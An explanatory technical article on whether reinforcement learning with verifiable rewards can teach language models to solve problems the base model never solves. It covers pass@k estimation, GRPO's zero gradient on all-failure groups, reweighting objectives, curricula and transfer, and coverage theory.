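# Can reinforcement learning solve problems the base model never solves? Exploration, transfer and training curricula

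## What does it mean for a problem to be absent from a model's distribution?

Reinforcement learning (RL) methods train a system by scoring its attempts at a task with a reward and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply RL after the main training on text, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, which RL researchers call a policy, and each response is a draw from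 that distribution. The base model is the model before the RL stage under discussion, and it may already have had training beyond pretraining. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from purely pretrained models in mathematics and from models with further fine-tuning in programming.

A rollout is one complete sampled attempt at a problem, and the pass rate, written p, is the probability that a rollout succeeds. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks each rollout, either against a known answer or by running the code on tests, and usually assigns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With these rewards, the expected reward on a problem equals its pass rate.

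RL reinforces successes, so it has nothing to reinforce on a problem the model never solves. But training might still lead the model to start solving such a problem.

Reinforcement learning might solve problems the base model never solves through transfer, a change in performance on one set of problems that results from training on another. Skills learned on solvable problems might combine to solve a harder one. A curriculum, a rule for which problems the model trains on and when, is a deliberate attempt to make this happen. Whether it can work matters for much of the available training material. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) ran a four-billion-parameter model on DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used set of mathematics problems, and the model produced a correct rollout for fewer than half of the problems in 32 attempts at each.

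### Three meanings of "absent"

A solution can be called absent from a model's distribution if its probability is exactly zero, but this never happens with plain sampling. The network computes a finite score for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each score by a setting called the temperature, raising e to the result, and dividing by the sum over all tokens. Since e raised to any finite power is positive, every token has a positive probability, and so does every finite response that the generation rules permit, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. At temperature 1 the sampler uses the model's own distribution, and lower temperatures concentrate it on the likelier tokens without removing any. This guarantee has little practical value, because the probability can be extremely small. With a vocabulary of 100,000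 tokens, choosing tokens uniformly at random would produce a given ten-token answer with probability 10^-50.

The generation rules, however, can make a solution's probability exactly zero. Many evaluations use top-p sampling, which at each step keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, often 0.95, and discards the rest. A solution that needs a discarded token at even one step has probability zero. So does a solution longer than the permitted response, and Qu and colleagues warn that a tight length limit can make easy problems look hard. The problem itself has a pass rate of zero only if the rules exclude every correct solution. Even when they don't, the settings can affect results. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) re-examined a method that had seemed to beat plain repeated sampling on a mathematics benchmark. The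 original comparison sampled the baseline with top-p at 0.5 and temperature 0.8. When they ran both methods with top-p at 0.95 and temperature 1, the advantage largely disappeared.

In everyday use, "absent" more often means that success is possible but too rare to appear in the rollouts anyone has drawn. Wu and colleagues give an example from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles. A base model with 1.5 billion parameters solved none of the dice problems within 4 attempts each, and an experimenter who stopped there would have recorded the whole task as beyond the model. But it solved 32% of the problems within 128 attempts, 48% within 1,024, and all of them within 8,192.

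A solution may also need a component the model lacks, such as a theorem or procedure that its training never conveyed. The softmax still gives such a solution a positive probability, but only about that of producing the right tokens by luck. This case differs from ordinary rarity in its cause, which determines what might help. In a five-step example from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), each step succeeds with probability 0.3, so the whole succeeds with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. Practice that raises every step to 0.7 raises the whole to about 0.17. But if one of the five steps has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, perfecting the other four leaves the pass rate at one in a billion. Wu and colleagues have something like this in mind when they say RLVR is unlikely to draw advanced reasoning out of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

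Sampling rollouts can show only that success is rare, and the number of rollouts limits how low a pass rate can be detected. One verified success proves that the pass rate is above zero, provided that the verifier is right. A run of failures does not prove that the pass rate is zero or that a component is missing. If an event's probability is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no instance of it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that sampling therefore cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

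A researcher who has one correct solution can compute its probability token by token and check whether top-p sampling would have excluded it. But this doesn't give the pass rate, which is the sum of the probabilities of all correct solutions, because for most problems nobody can list them all. To show that a component is missing, an experimenter has to control what the model learned before RL, or supply the suspected component and check whether the pass rate changes.

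### Measuring rare success: pass@k

The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds. If the rollouts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers average pass@k over the problems in a benchmark. A problem with a pass rate of 0.001 has a pass@1 of 0.1%, a pass@256 of about 23% and a pass@1024 of about 64%, so it looks hopeless or fairly tractable depending on k.

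Two models can also have the same average pass@1 but very different averages at pass@256. If a model has a 10% pass rate on every problem in a benchmark, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, both are 10%. A training method can raise one of these averages while lowering the other, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256.

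Nobody observes p directly, so pass@k has to come from a finite sample. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator now in general use. Draw n rollouts on a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c successes. Then

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k rollouts, picked from the n, that contain no success. (If fewer than k rollouts failed, no such group exists and the estimate is 1.)

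Chen and colleagues show that estimating the pass rate as c/n and putting it into the first formula gives a biased result. For k above 1, the result is too low on average, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows, so an overestimate of p adds less than an equal underestimate takes away. For example, if 200 rollouts contain one success, this method gives a pass@100 of 1 − 0.995^100, about 39%. The estimator gives exactly 50%, because a randomly chosen half of the rollouts includes the single success half of the time.

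The formula assumes that each rollout is an independent draw from the model's output distribution. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that its estimates vary less when n is comfortably larger than k. Published curves often extend to k = n, however. Yue and colleagues, for example, set n to the largest k they plot. At that point, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any rollout succeeded and 0 if none did, so a single lucky rollout can change it from 0 to 1.

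Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings. For one model that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety among the attempts helps more when k is large.

When k is large, a model can also reach the correct answer by guessing. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular benchmark, asks for an integer from 0 to 999. Uniform guessing therefore has a pass rate of 0.001 and would answer about 64% of the questions correctly at least once in 1,024 tries. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates only up to k = 32 for this reason. Yue and colleagues use larger k but read a sample of the successful mathematical solutions by hand, and they trust results on programming problems more because a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

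### What a run of failures shows

If 128 rollouts on a problem all fail, the estimator returns 0 for every k up to 128, but the pass rate may still be positive. The 95% upper confidence bound on the pass rate is the value of p at which 128 straight failures would have a probability of 5%. Solving (1 − p)^128 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/128), or about 2.3%. The data don't rule out any smaller pass rate. Wu and colleagues give the general bound for n rollouts as 1 − α^(1/n) at confidence 1 − α, which is close to 3/n at 95% confidence. The table gives this bound for several rollout budgets, along with the probability that a problem with a pass rate of 0.001 would show no successes.

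| Rollouts, all failed | Pass rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of this result if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 99% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 97% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 88% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 36% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 0.03% |

"Unsolved" therefore needs a number beside it: unsolved in 32 rollouts is a much weaker statement than unsolved in 8,192.

Results from Labiad and colleagues show directly how weak such statements can be. They set aside 1,000 mathematics problems that a model with 32 billion parameters had failed to solve in 128 rollouts each. When the same model, with no further training, made another 128 attempts at each problem in the main evaluation, it solved 19.0% of the problems. Another language model graded the answers, so some of these successes may be grading errors, but the bound gives reason to expect a result like this, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time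 will fail 128 times in a row more than a quarter of the time.

The 95% confidence level applies to a problem picked in advance, but researchers usually search a large pool for problems with no successes, which favors problems the model failed by chance. If every problem in the pool had a 3% pass rate, the model would still fail all 128 attempts on about one problem in fifty, and the 2.3% bound would be wrong for each of those. If researchers then train the model and retest it on the selected problems, they will see some "new" successes even if the training did nothing. To correct for this, they can give the base model a fresh set of rollouts on the same problems.

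The same limit applies to whole benchmarks. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) works out what n rollouts per problem can establish about the spread of pass rates. A moderate n is enough to estimate closely the share of problems that a model solves at least half the time. But the data support only a lower bound on the share it could ever solve, and that bound is at least the share solved once or more. The upper bound stays close to 100% as long as some problems remain unsolved, since each of those may have a small positive pass rate. For k far above n, the data likewise support only a lower bound on pass@k.

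### Sharpening and expansion

When a model solves problems after RL that it did not solve before, researchers interpret the gain in two ways. One is sharpening, in which RL raises the probability of responses that the base model already samples. The other is expansion, in which RL enables the model to solve problems that the base model did not solve within the same sampling budget. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) describes the debate as unresolved.

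The word "sharpening" originally had a narrower meaning. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines it as shifting a base model towards the responses it is most confident in, with no outside check on whether they are right. Mittal and colleagues use the word this way when they compare sharpening with training on a task reward. In the dispute over RLVR, it usually also covers training with a verifier, as long as the base model could already produce the successes that the training reinforces.

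The two readings predict different pass@k curves. If RL only sharpens, the trained model should do better at k = 1, but the two curves should meet at large k. If RL expands, the trained model should stay ahead at every k. Yue and colleagues use such curves to argue for sharpening. *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for information over many steps, reports expansion because the trained model's best score in two attempts exceeds the base model's best in sixteen. Sixteen straight failures show only that a pass rate is probably below about 17%, so this is expansion relative to a small budget. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) allows for both effects, with early training narrowing what the model can solve and prolonged training widening it.

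The dice problems show how much the label depends on the budget. In that comparison, the model solved 82% of them within 4 attempts after RL, while the base model solved none. Under the definition above, this is expansion at a budget of 4. Within 8,192 attempts, both models solved all the problems, so at that budget the same gain counts as sharpening.

A trained model may gain some problems and lose others, which averages can hide. Wu and colleagues therefore compare the models question by question. They count a question as preserved if both models solve it, as expansion if only the trained model does, and as shrinkage if only the base model does. In one comparison, each model solved 12 questions of a benchmark, but only 10 were the same. With numbers that small, sampling luck could explain the difference, since a question with a low pass rate may be solved in one run but not the next.

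Both readings can be true, even with unlimited rollouts. In the five-step example, the model could already perform every step, and RL makes each one more reliable. This raises the success rate on the whole problem from about one rollout in 400 to one in six. Someone who measures the individual steps will report sharpening, while someone who samples the whole problem 32 times before and after RL will very probably report expansion.

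## Why does RL learn nothing from a problem it never solves?

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute token probabilities. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is how fast that quantity rises as each parameter increases, and a training step moves the parameters a short way in the gradient's direction. On a single problem with a reward of 1 or 0, the goal of RL is to raise the pass rate p. The gradient of p shows what each rollout contributes to a step.

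### The policy gradient

Let π(y) be the probability of a response y, and r(y) its reward. The pass rate is the total probability of the correct responses:

p = Σ π(y) r(y).

The parameters affect π but not the verifier, so

∇p = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it runs over every possible response. But the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and substituting this turns the sum into an average over responses drawn from the model:

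∇p = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)].

A sample of N rollouts then gives an estimate:

∇p ≈ (1/N) Σ r_i ∇log π(y_i).

This is the REINFORCE estimator, which most RL methods for language models build on. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇log π(y_i) makes rollout i more likely. Each success contributes its own direction to the estimate, and each failure contributes nothing because its reward is zero. If all N rollouts fail, the estimate is exactly zero.

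The true gradient is generally not zero, since p is positive under plain sampling. Only correct responses contribute to it, so

∇p = p × (average of ∇log π(y) over correct responses).

A low pass rate therefore shrinks the gradient itself and also makes most estimates of it zero.

In practice, trainers subtract a baseline from each reward to reduce noise, and the difference is called the advantage. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) explain in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the rollout being scored. This is because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π(y) over everything the model might produce is zero, and so is any constant multiple of it.

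### A group of failures under GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for RLVR, takes its baseline from a group of G rollouts on the same problem. If r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update adds up A_i ∇log π(y_i) over the group, with limits on how far one step can go. If one rollout in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.47 and each failure gets about −0.35. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work through what happens when every rollout fails:

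- Every reward is zero: r_i = 0.
- The mean is zero: r̄ = 0.
- The rewards do not vary: σ = 0.
- Every advantage is zero: A_i = (0 − 0) / (0 + ε) = 0.
- The update is zero: Σ 0 × ∇log π(y_i) = 0.

When every rollout in a group succeeds, the advantages are also zero, because every reward equals the mean. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by σ, but each reward's difference from the mean is still zero. The derivation assumes a reward of 1 or 0, but partial credit could give two failed rollouts different rewards and so restore a training signal.

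*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run that failed in this way. The task was far beyond the base model and the reward was binary. Every attempt in every group failed, so the reward stayed at 0.000 for all 156 steps. Verma's remedy was to start with an easier task, increase the difficulty gradually, and check before training that some groups contain both successes and failures.

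However, the reward can stay at zero even when the task is not too hard. In Verma's first run on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every rollout before it could finish. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of rollouts were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of a maximum of about 3.

### How often a group contains a success

The probability that a group of G rollouts contains at least one success is pass@k with k = G:

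1 − (1 − p)^G.

For p = 0.0001 and G = 16, the chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.16%. Only about one group in 625 would give GRPO anything to reinforce. When p is this small, the chance is roughly G × p, so groups ten times as large would contain a success about ten times as often, but sampling them would take ten times as much compute.

A group of attempts that all succeed also provides no learning signal, so *DRIFT* (2026) uses the probability that a group contains both successes and failures, 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate and G is the group size. With groups of 8, this probability is at least 83% for pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8, and it falls towards zero as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1.

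Groups with no successes are common in training. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports a run with groups of 16 in which nearly 45% of groups had no successes early in training and about 35% still had none at the end. A run can still make progress under these conditions. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because 70% of steps showed zero reward, but the model was learning steadily from the others.

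A model can also learn nothing from a problem for a long time and then start learning from it. If a run returned to a problem 1,000 times, with 16 attempts each time, and the pass rate stayed at 0.0001, the chance of at least one success would be about 80%. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until a lucky success, after which the model learned the problem quickly.

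### Learning from failures

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails, because it compares each rollout only with the others in the group. Other methods do change the parameters after such a group, but the change may not make correct responses more likely.

Since the average of ∇log π(y) over all responses is zero, the averages over failures and successes have to balance:

average over failures = −(p / (1 − p)) × average over successes.

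Making failures less likely does, on average, make successes more likely, but the average failure carries only p / (1 − p) as much signal as the average success, where p is the pass rate. At p = 0.0001, that is about a ten-thousandth. The rest of the step depends on which failures were sampled. If p is exactly zero, the step contains no useful signal.

A **learned critic**, or value model, is a second network that predicts the reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses its prediction as the baseline, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes GRPO as following PPO's approach without this network. If the critic predicts 0.3 and every rollout fails, each rollout has an advantage of −0.3 and the parameters change. But after enough failures, an accurate critic will predict zero for the problem, and the signal disappears. A critic could also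 predict higher rewards for more promising partial solutions, which would help even within failed rollouts, but it would have to learn this from successes somewhere.

Repeated updates on failures can also do harm. *Action Guidance* (2020) reports that in an early experiment with a real-time strategy game, an agent with a learned value function sometimes settled too soon on a poor policy with little variety in its actions. The researchers suspected the cause was too many updates from games with no reward, so they skipped those updates.

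**Penalties on failed rollouts.** *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary rollout with the maximum reward to each group when computing advantages. In a group of eight failures, each then gets the same advantage of about −0.33, so the balance above applies and the penalty favours correct responses only in proportion to p. *Don't Waste Mistakes* instead varies the penalty with the model's confidence in the failed response. Larger penalties for confident errors would spread probability over other responses, but these may also be wrong.

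The usual exploration bonus rewards entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. This bonus has a gradient even when every rollout fails, but it rewards useless variety as much as useful variety. Qu and colleagues tried it on problems that a four-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 rollouts each. Ordinary RL eventually earned a reward on about 6% of them. Adding the bonus didn't clearly change the share of problems the model could solve, and entropy rose out of control early in training and never recovered. Loosening GRPO's limit on how much one step can raise a token's probability was meant to make rare successes count for more. It also increased entropy, and the model didn't solve noticeably more problems.

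Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies on a task where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had no successes. The model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Ordinary RL failed, and so did VinePPO, which values each intermediate step by sampling continuations from it. If every continuation fails, every step has a value of zero and none earns credit.

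Prakash and Buvanesh also tested a method that takes its step values from a second model. They tried two second models, which could solve about 65% and 85% of the graphs, and got a signal on at least half of the steps. The model in training still failed, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the second model behaved too differently from the model in training. All the methods worked on a smaller graph, where the base model started with a success rate of about 20%. VinePPO's failure follows from its formula, but the failure with a second model is weaker evidence because it comes from one small model and the researchers' own implementation.

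### Giving rare successes more weight

Other methods change how much each problem counts. Their gradients average w(p) ∇p over problems, where p is the pass rate and w(p) is the problem's weight. Ordinary RL gives every problem a weight of 1. The table compares it with four alternatives on a problem that the model solves half the time and one that it solves once in 10,000 rollouts.

| Objective | Weight w(p) | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.0001 |
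|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 1 / √(p(1 − p)) | 2 | 100 |
| Pass@16 | 16(1 − p)^15 | 0.0005 | 16 |
| MaxRL, order 16 | (1 − (1 − p)^16) / p | 2 | 16 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 / p | 2 | 10,000 |

(The GRPO formula assumes an accurate estimate of σ. With groups of 16, its weight at p = 0.0001 is only about 4.)

Maximum-likelihood training raises log p instead of p. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, the division by p cancels the factor of p that makes the ordinary gradient small on hard problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which approximates this objective by dividing the REINFORCE sum by the number of successes, K, instead of the number of rollouts, N. If one of 16 rollouts succeeds, it counts sixteen times as much as in REINFORCE. If none succeeds, MaxRL sets the gradient to zero. The weight it gives a problem's gradient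 therefore cannot exceed N, while the true maximum-likelihood weight, 1/p, grows without limit as p falls.

MaxRL makes good use of the successes it gets. In an image-classification test with low initial pass rates, ordinary RL barely improved, while MaxRL came close to exact maximum-likelihood training when given enough rollouts. On mazes, MaxRL with 4 rollouts per problem did better than ordinary RL with 128, although some supervised training had first given the model a non-zero pass rate. In mathematics, with base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL produced at least one correct rollout for more training problems than GRPO did. Skipping groups in which every rollout failed worked better than penalising all the rollouts in them.

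Pass@k objectives reward a set of rollouts for containing at least one success. The derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so the gradient is

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) interprets this as the ordinary gradient weighted by the probability that k − 1 other rollouts all fail. Problems that the model often solves contribute almost nothing to it, and rare successes count up to k times as much.

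Walder and Karkhanis derive an unbiased estimator of this gradient from n rollouts. Each success has a weight of k/n, and each failure has a weight of k/n times the pass@(k−1) estimated from the other rollouts. With 16 rollouts, k = 8 and one success, the success has a weight of 0.5 and each failure has a weight of about 0.23. If no rollout succeeds, every weight is zero.

Experiments with these objectives seem to disagree. Walder and Karkhanis trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with k = 8. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, its pass@16 was 48.4%, compared with 42.6% for ordinary training, while its pass@1 was slightly lower. They also report that the method restarted learning on hard task sets where ordinary RL had stalled. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports steady gains in pass@k, without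 any loss at pass@1. But Qu and colleagues found that, among problems with no successes in 128 rollouts, fewer became solvable when k was larger. They argue that giving credit to failures narrows the gap between a rare success and the failures around it.

The difference in starting points probably explains much of this. If training stalls on a set of problems that the model still occasionally solves, giving extra weight to those successes can help, but this has no effect when there are no successes. A related method, which optimizes for at least one success among N rollouts, failed badly in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments. When failure is almost certain, it gives failed rollouts very large weights, which made the model repeat the same characters.

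### Counting successful groups

A model may need more than one success to learn a new behaviour. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) investigated how many successes a training run needs. They trained small language models from scratch on games they had generated, so they could control how often a base model took the right action.

In each game, the player must remove obstacles blocking the exit from a room. Each obstacle comes with two tools, such as a key and a hammer for a locked chest. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In a changed world, the hammer works and the key never does. A failed attempt always produces the message "nothing", so the player cannot tell bad luck from a changed world.

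If 5% of chests have changed, the probability that a particular chest has changed is 21% after the key fails once, 57% after it fails twice and 87% after it fails three times. Switching to the hammer is better once this probability exceeds about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches. The experiments tested nine such rules, each with its own obstacle and default tool.

The researchers trained each base model on 9 million games. To make the right action rare, they mixed games from two players. One switched tools according to these probabilities, and the other kept using the default tool until it had failed four times. The frequency of the switch after two failures ranged from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000 in the data. The researchers then ran GRPO for 200 steps of 512 rollouts, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time.

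At the highest frequency, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch, but none of 90 runs did when the frequency was one decision in 232 or lower. Training even cut the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

The outcome depended on the expected number of successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one rollout switches at the right time and wins. Let q_i be the base model's probability of doing this on problem i, N the group size, and r the number of times the run presents each problem. The expected number is

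D = Σ r(1 − (1 − q_i)^N),

which adds up the group-success formula over the whole run. It requires only the base model, so a researcher can compute it before RL begins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues said that a run "took off" if it learned more than half of the nine rules. In a curve fitted to 400 runs, the chance of taking off was about 10% at 10 expected successful groups, 50% at 35 and 90% at 80.

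**Groups and attempts.** The number of successful rollouts was a worse predictor. Every run had 102,400 rollouts, but 9 out of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 and with groups of 16, compared with 3 for groups of 64 and 1 for groups of 256. The researchers explain that a second success in a group adds little because the first already pushes the model towards the hammer. The puzzle's design also matters. A run with groups of 256 sees only 400 problems, of which only about 20 have a changed world, so it cannot reach 35 successful groups however many rollouts succeed.

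Showing each of the 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of runs that took off from 1 to 10 out of 10. This also meant eight times as many rollouts, but repetition helped even when the total number of groups stayed the same. In that case, with groups of 4, the number of successful runs rose from 6 to 10 out of 10 as presentations per problem rose from 1 to 32. The formula predicted about 6 at every level of repetition, because it uses the base model's success rates and ignores improvement during training. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times and about 2.5-fold on problems it had not seen.

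**Larger budgets.** The researchers returned to the switch that appeared in one decision in 232, which no run had learned, and gave it four or eight times the original budget. This time 15 of 20 runs learned it, against a prediction of 15.1. The curve was fitted partly to these 20 runs, so the close match does not independently confirm it. But the result does show that RL can discover this action and that the original budget was too small. For a switch ten times rarer, the formula implies that a run would have even odds of learning it with about 40 times the original budget.

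Splitting a budget among several fresh starts from the base model made success less likely. Out of 10 seeds, 9 succeeded with one start, 7 with two, 5 with four and 3 with eight. Each restart discarded the progress the model had made towards its first successes.

The researchers also tried twelve changes to the training recipe, including changes to the learning rate, optimizer, form of GRPO and model size. Across 910 runs, including some with the original recipe, the count of successful groups always predicted the outcome better than the count of attempts or of distinct problems. Runs with a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer needed two to three times as many successful groups, while model size made no detectable difference. The fitted curve could not predict this threshold for recipes outside the range tested.

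In the main experiment on rarity, 138 of 210 runs learned none of the nine rules, 53 learned all nine, and only 19 learned some but not all. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching to that tool on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had apparently learned from its successes on the other rules to try the alternative tool whenever the default fails.

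These results come from models with at most 85 million parameters and a templated language of 108 tokens. All nine rules also have the same structure, which may be why they rose or fell together. The researchers tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, a language model with ordinary pretraining, but it won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid actions, and they could not run RL on it. The figure of 35 is therefore no guide to training in mathematics or programming. Counting successful groups may also apply there, but using the formula requires an estimate of how often the base model produces the desired behaviour.

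### One problem alone and many problems together

The argument is sound for a single problem considered in isolation. With a binary reward, a group of failures gives GRPO no gradient. Other methods do respond to failures, but failures contain almost no information about what a correct solution looks like. The model therefore has to produce a success by chance, and how long that takes on average depends on its pass rate. More rollouts shorten the wait, and a hint could raise the pass rate.

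The argument would extend to a whole set of problems if each had its own parameters, because training on one could not affect the others. A language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose a training step on problem A moves the parameters by a small amount d. The pass rate p_B on an unsolved problem B then changes by approximately

change in log p_B ≈ d · (average of ∇log π(y) over correct responses to B),

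where the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The pass rate itself does not appear on the right-hand side. Training on A can therefore multiply a pass rate of one in a million by as large a factor as a pass rate of one in ten, if the step points in a direction that favours correct responses to B. Enough steps of this kind could make B solvable before the model has had a single success on it.

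Training on other problems may help or hinder progress on a hard one. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard and one easy problem together, progress on the hard problem was slightly faster if the easy one was closely related and substantially slower if it was unrelated. In Prakash and Buvanesh's graph task, adding smaller graphs with five branches of five nodes allowed ordinary RL to solve the large graphs on which every other method had failed. The zero-gradient argument is compatible with all of these outcomes because it describes only what a problem's own rollouts contribute to the gradient.

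## How much must the base model already cover, in theory?

Theorists describe the starting point of RL by its coverage, the probability the base model gives to good responses. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that poor coverage makes some part of learning inefficient. They differ on which part, and on whether they assume that training on one problem can change the model's chance of solving another.

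### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, compare the base model with the best policy, π*. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two give to any response y to any prompt x:

C = max π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x).

A large coefficient means poor coverage. For one problem with a reward of 1 or 0, many policies succeed every time. Wu and colleagues show that the one closest to the base model drops the wrong responses and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. It therefore divides the probability of each correct response by the base model's pass rate p, so C = 1/p. This is also the average number of rollouts needed to get the first success. The model learns what a correct response looks like only from successes, so the coefficient determines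 how many samples RL needs.

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage coefficient, 1/p | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Rollouts for a 95% chance of a success | 299 | about 3 million |
| Groups of 16 with at least one success | about 1 in 7 | about 1 in 62,500 |
| Natural logarithm of the coefficient | 4.6 | 13.8 |

The last row shows how much harder it is to find a rare response than to amplify it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, consider an ideal update that multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η is a step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t such updates, the expected reward is within ln(C)/(ηt) of the maximum. By this bound, amplifying the rarer response takes three times as many updates, but finding it takes ten thousand times as many rollouts.

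Huang and colleagues average 1/p over a set of problems, where p is the pass rate on each problem. If half of the problems have a pass rate of 0.01 and half have 0.000001, the average is about 500,000, and almost all of it comes from the harder half.

Many training recipes also penalise the model for moving away from the base model. The penalty is usually a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the trained model's responses. Foster and colleagues include this penalty when they define the best policy, so C cannot exceed e^(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This limit makes learning easier only because the penalty lowers the target. At p = 0.000001 and β = 0.1, even the best policy solves the problem only 2.2% of the time.

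### Zero probability and small probability

A model's support is the set of correct responses to which it gives a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues prove that RL cannot add anything to the base model's support if every rollout comes from the model in training. Training starts from the base model, so a correct response outside the base model's support starts with probability zero. If a response has probability zero at any step, the model never samples it, so it contributes nothing to the update and its probability stays at zero.

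The last step of this argument needs an extra assumption, because updates from other responses can change parameters that the missing response also depends on. The conclusion holds if each response has its own separate score, or if the missing response has zero probability because of a rule that training cannot change, such as a length limit. It can fail under top-p sampling, because training on other responses may raise a discarded token's score until the sampler keeps it.

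Since a softmax never produces exact zeros, Wu and colleagues add a second theorem about rare responses. Suppose the base model gives a response a probability of at most τ, and the KL divergence between the current model and the base model is at most δ. One more update multiplies the weight of rewarded responses by e^b and takes a share γ of its probability from a separate exploration distribution. The response's new probability is then at most

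γ + (1 − γ) e^b (τ + √(2δ)).

They conclude that rare responses stay negligible unless γ or τ is large. But the bound is loose. With τ = 0.000001, δ = 0.01, b = 1 and no exploration, it allows a probability of 38%. A tighter limit follows directly from the definition of KL divergence, where a divergence of 0.01 allows a one-in-a-million response to reach about 0.16%. The response is still rare, but about one in 40 groups of 16 responses would contain it, up from one in 62,500.

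The first theorem describes a support limit, which no number of rollouts can overcome, while the second describes a sampling limit, which depends on the budget and on how far training may move the model. A model can go from a pass rate of 0.000001 to certain success if training allows the KL divergence to reach 13.8, and some RLVR recipes have no KL penalty. The dice problems that a base model solved only after thousands of attempts were subject to a sampling limit, which RL removed.

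### Drawing enough responses

Foster and colleagues ask how many responses a learner must draw before it can output a nearly optimal policy. Each response has a fixed list of numbers, called features, and training adjusts one weight per feature, much like training only the last layer of a network. They assume that some setting of these weights gives the best policy. The learner can sample from the base model or from any policy it can reach by changing the weights.

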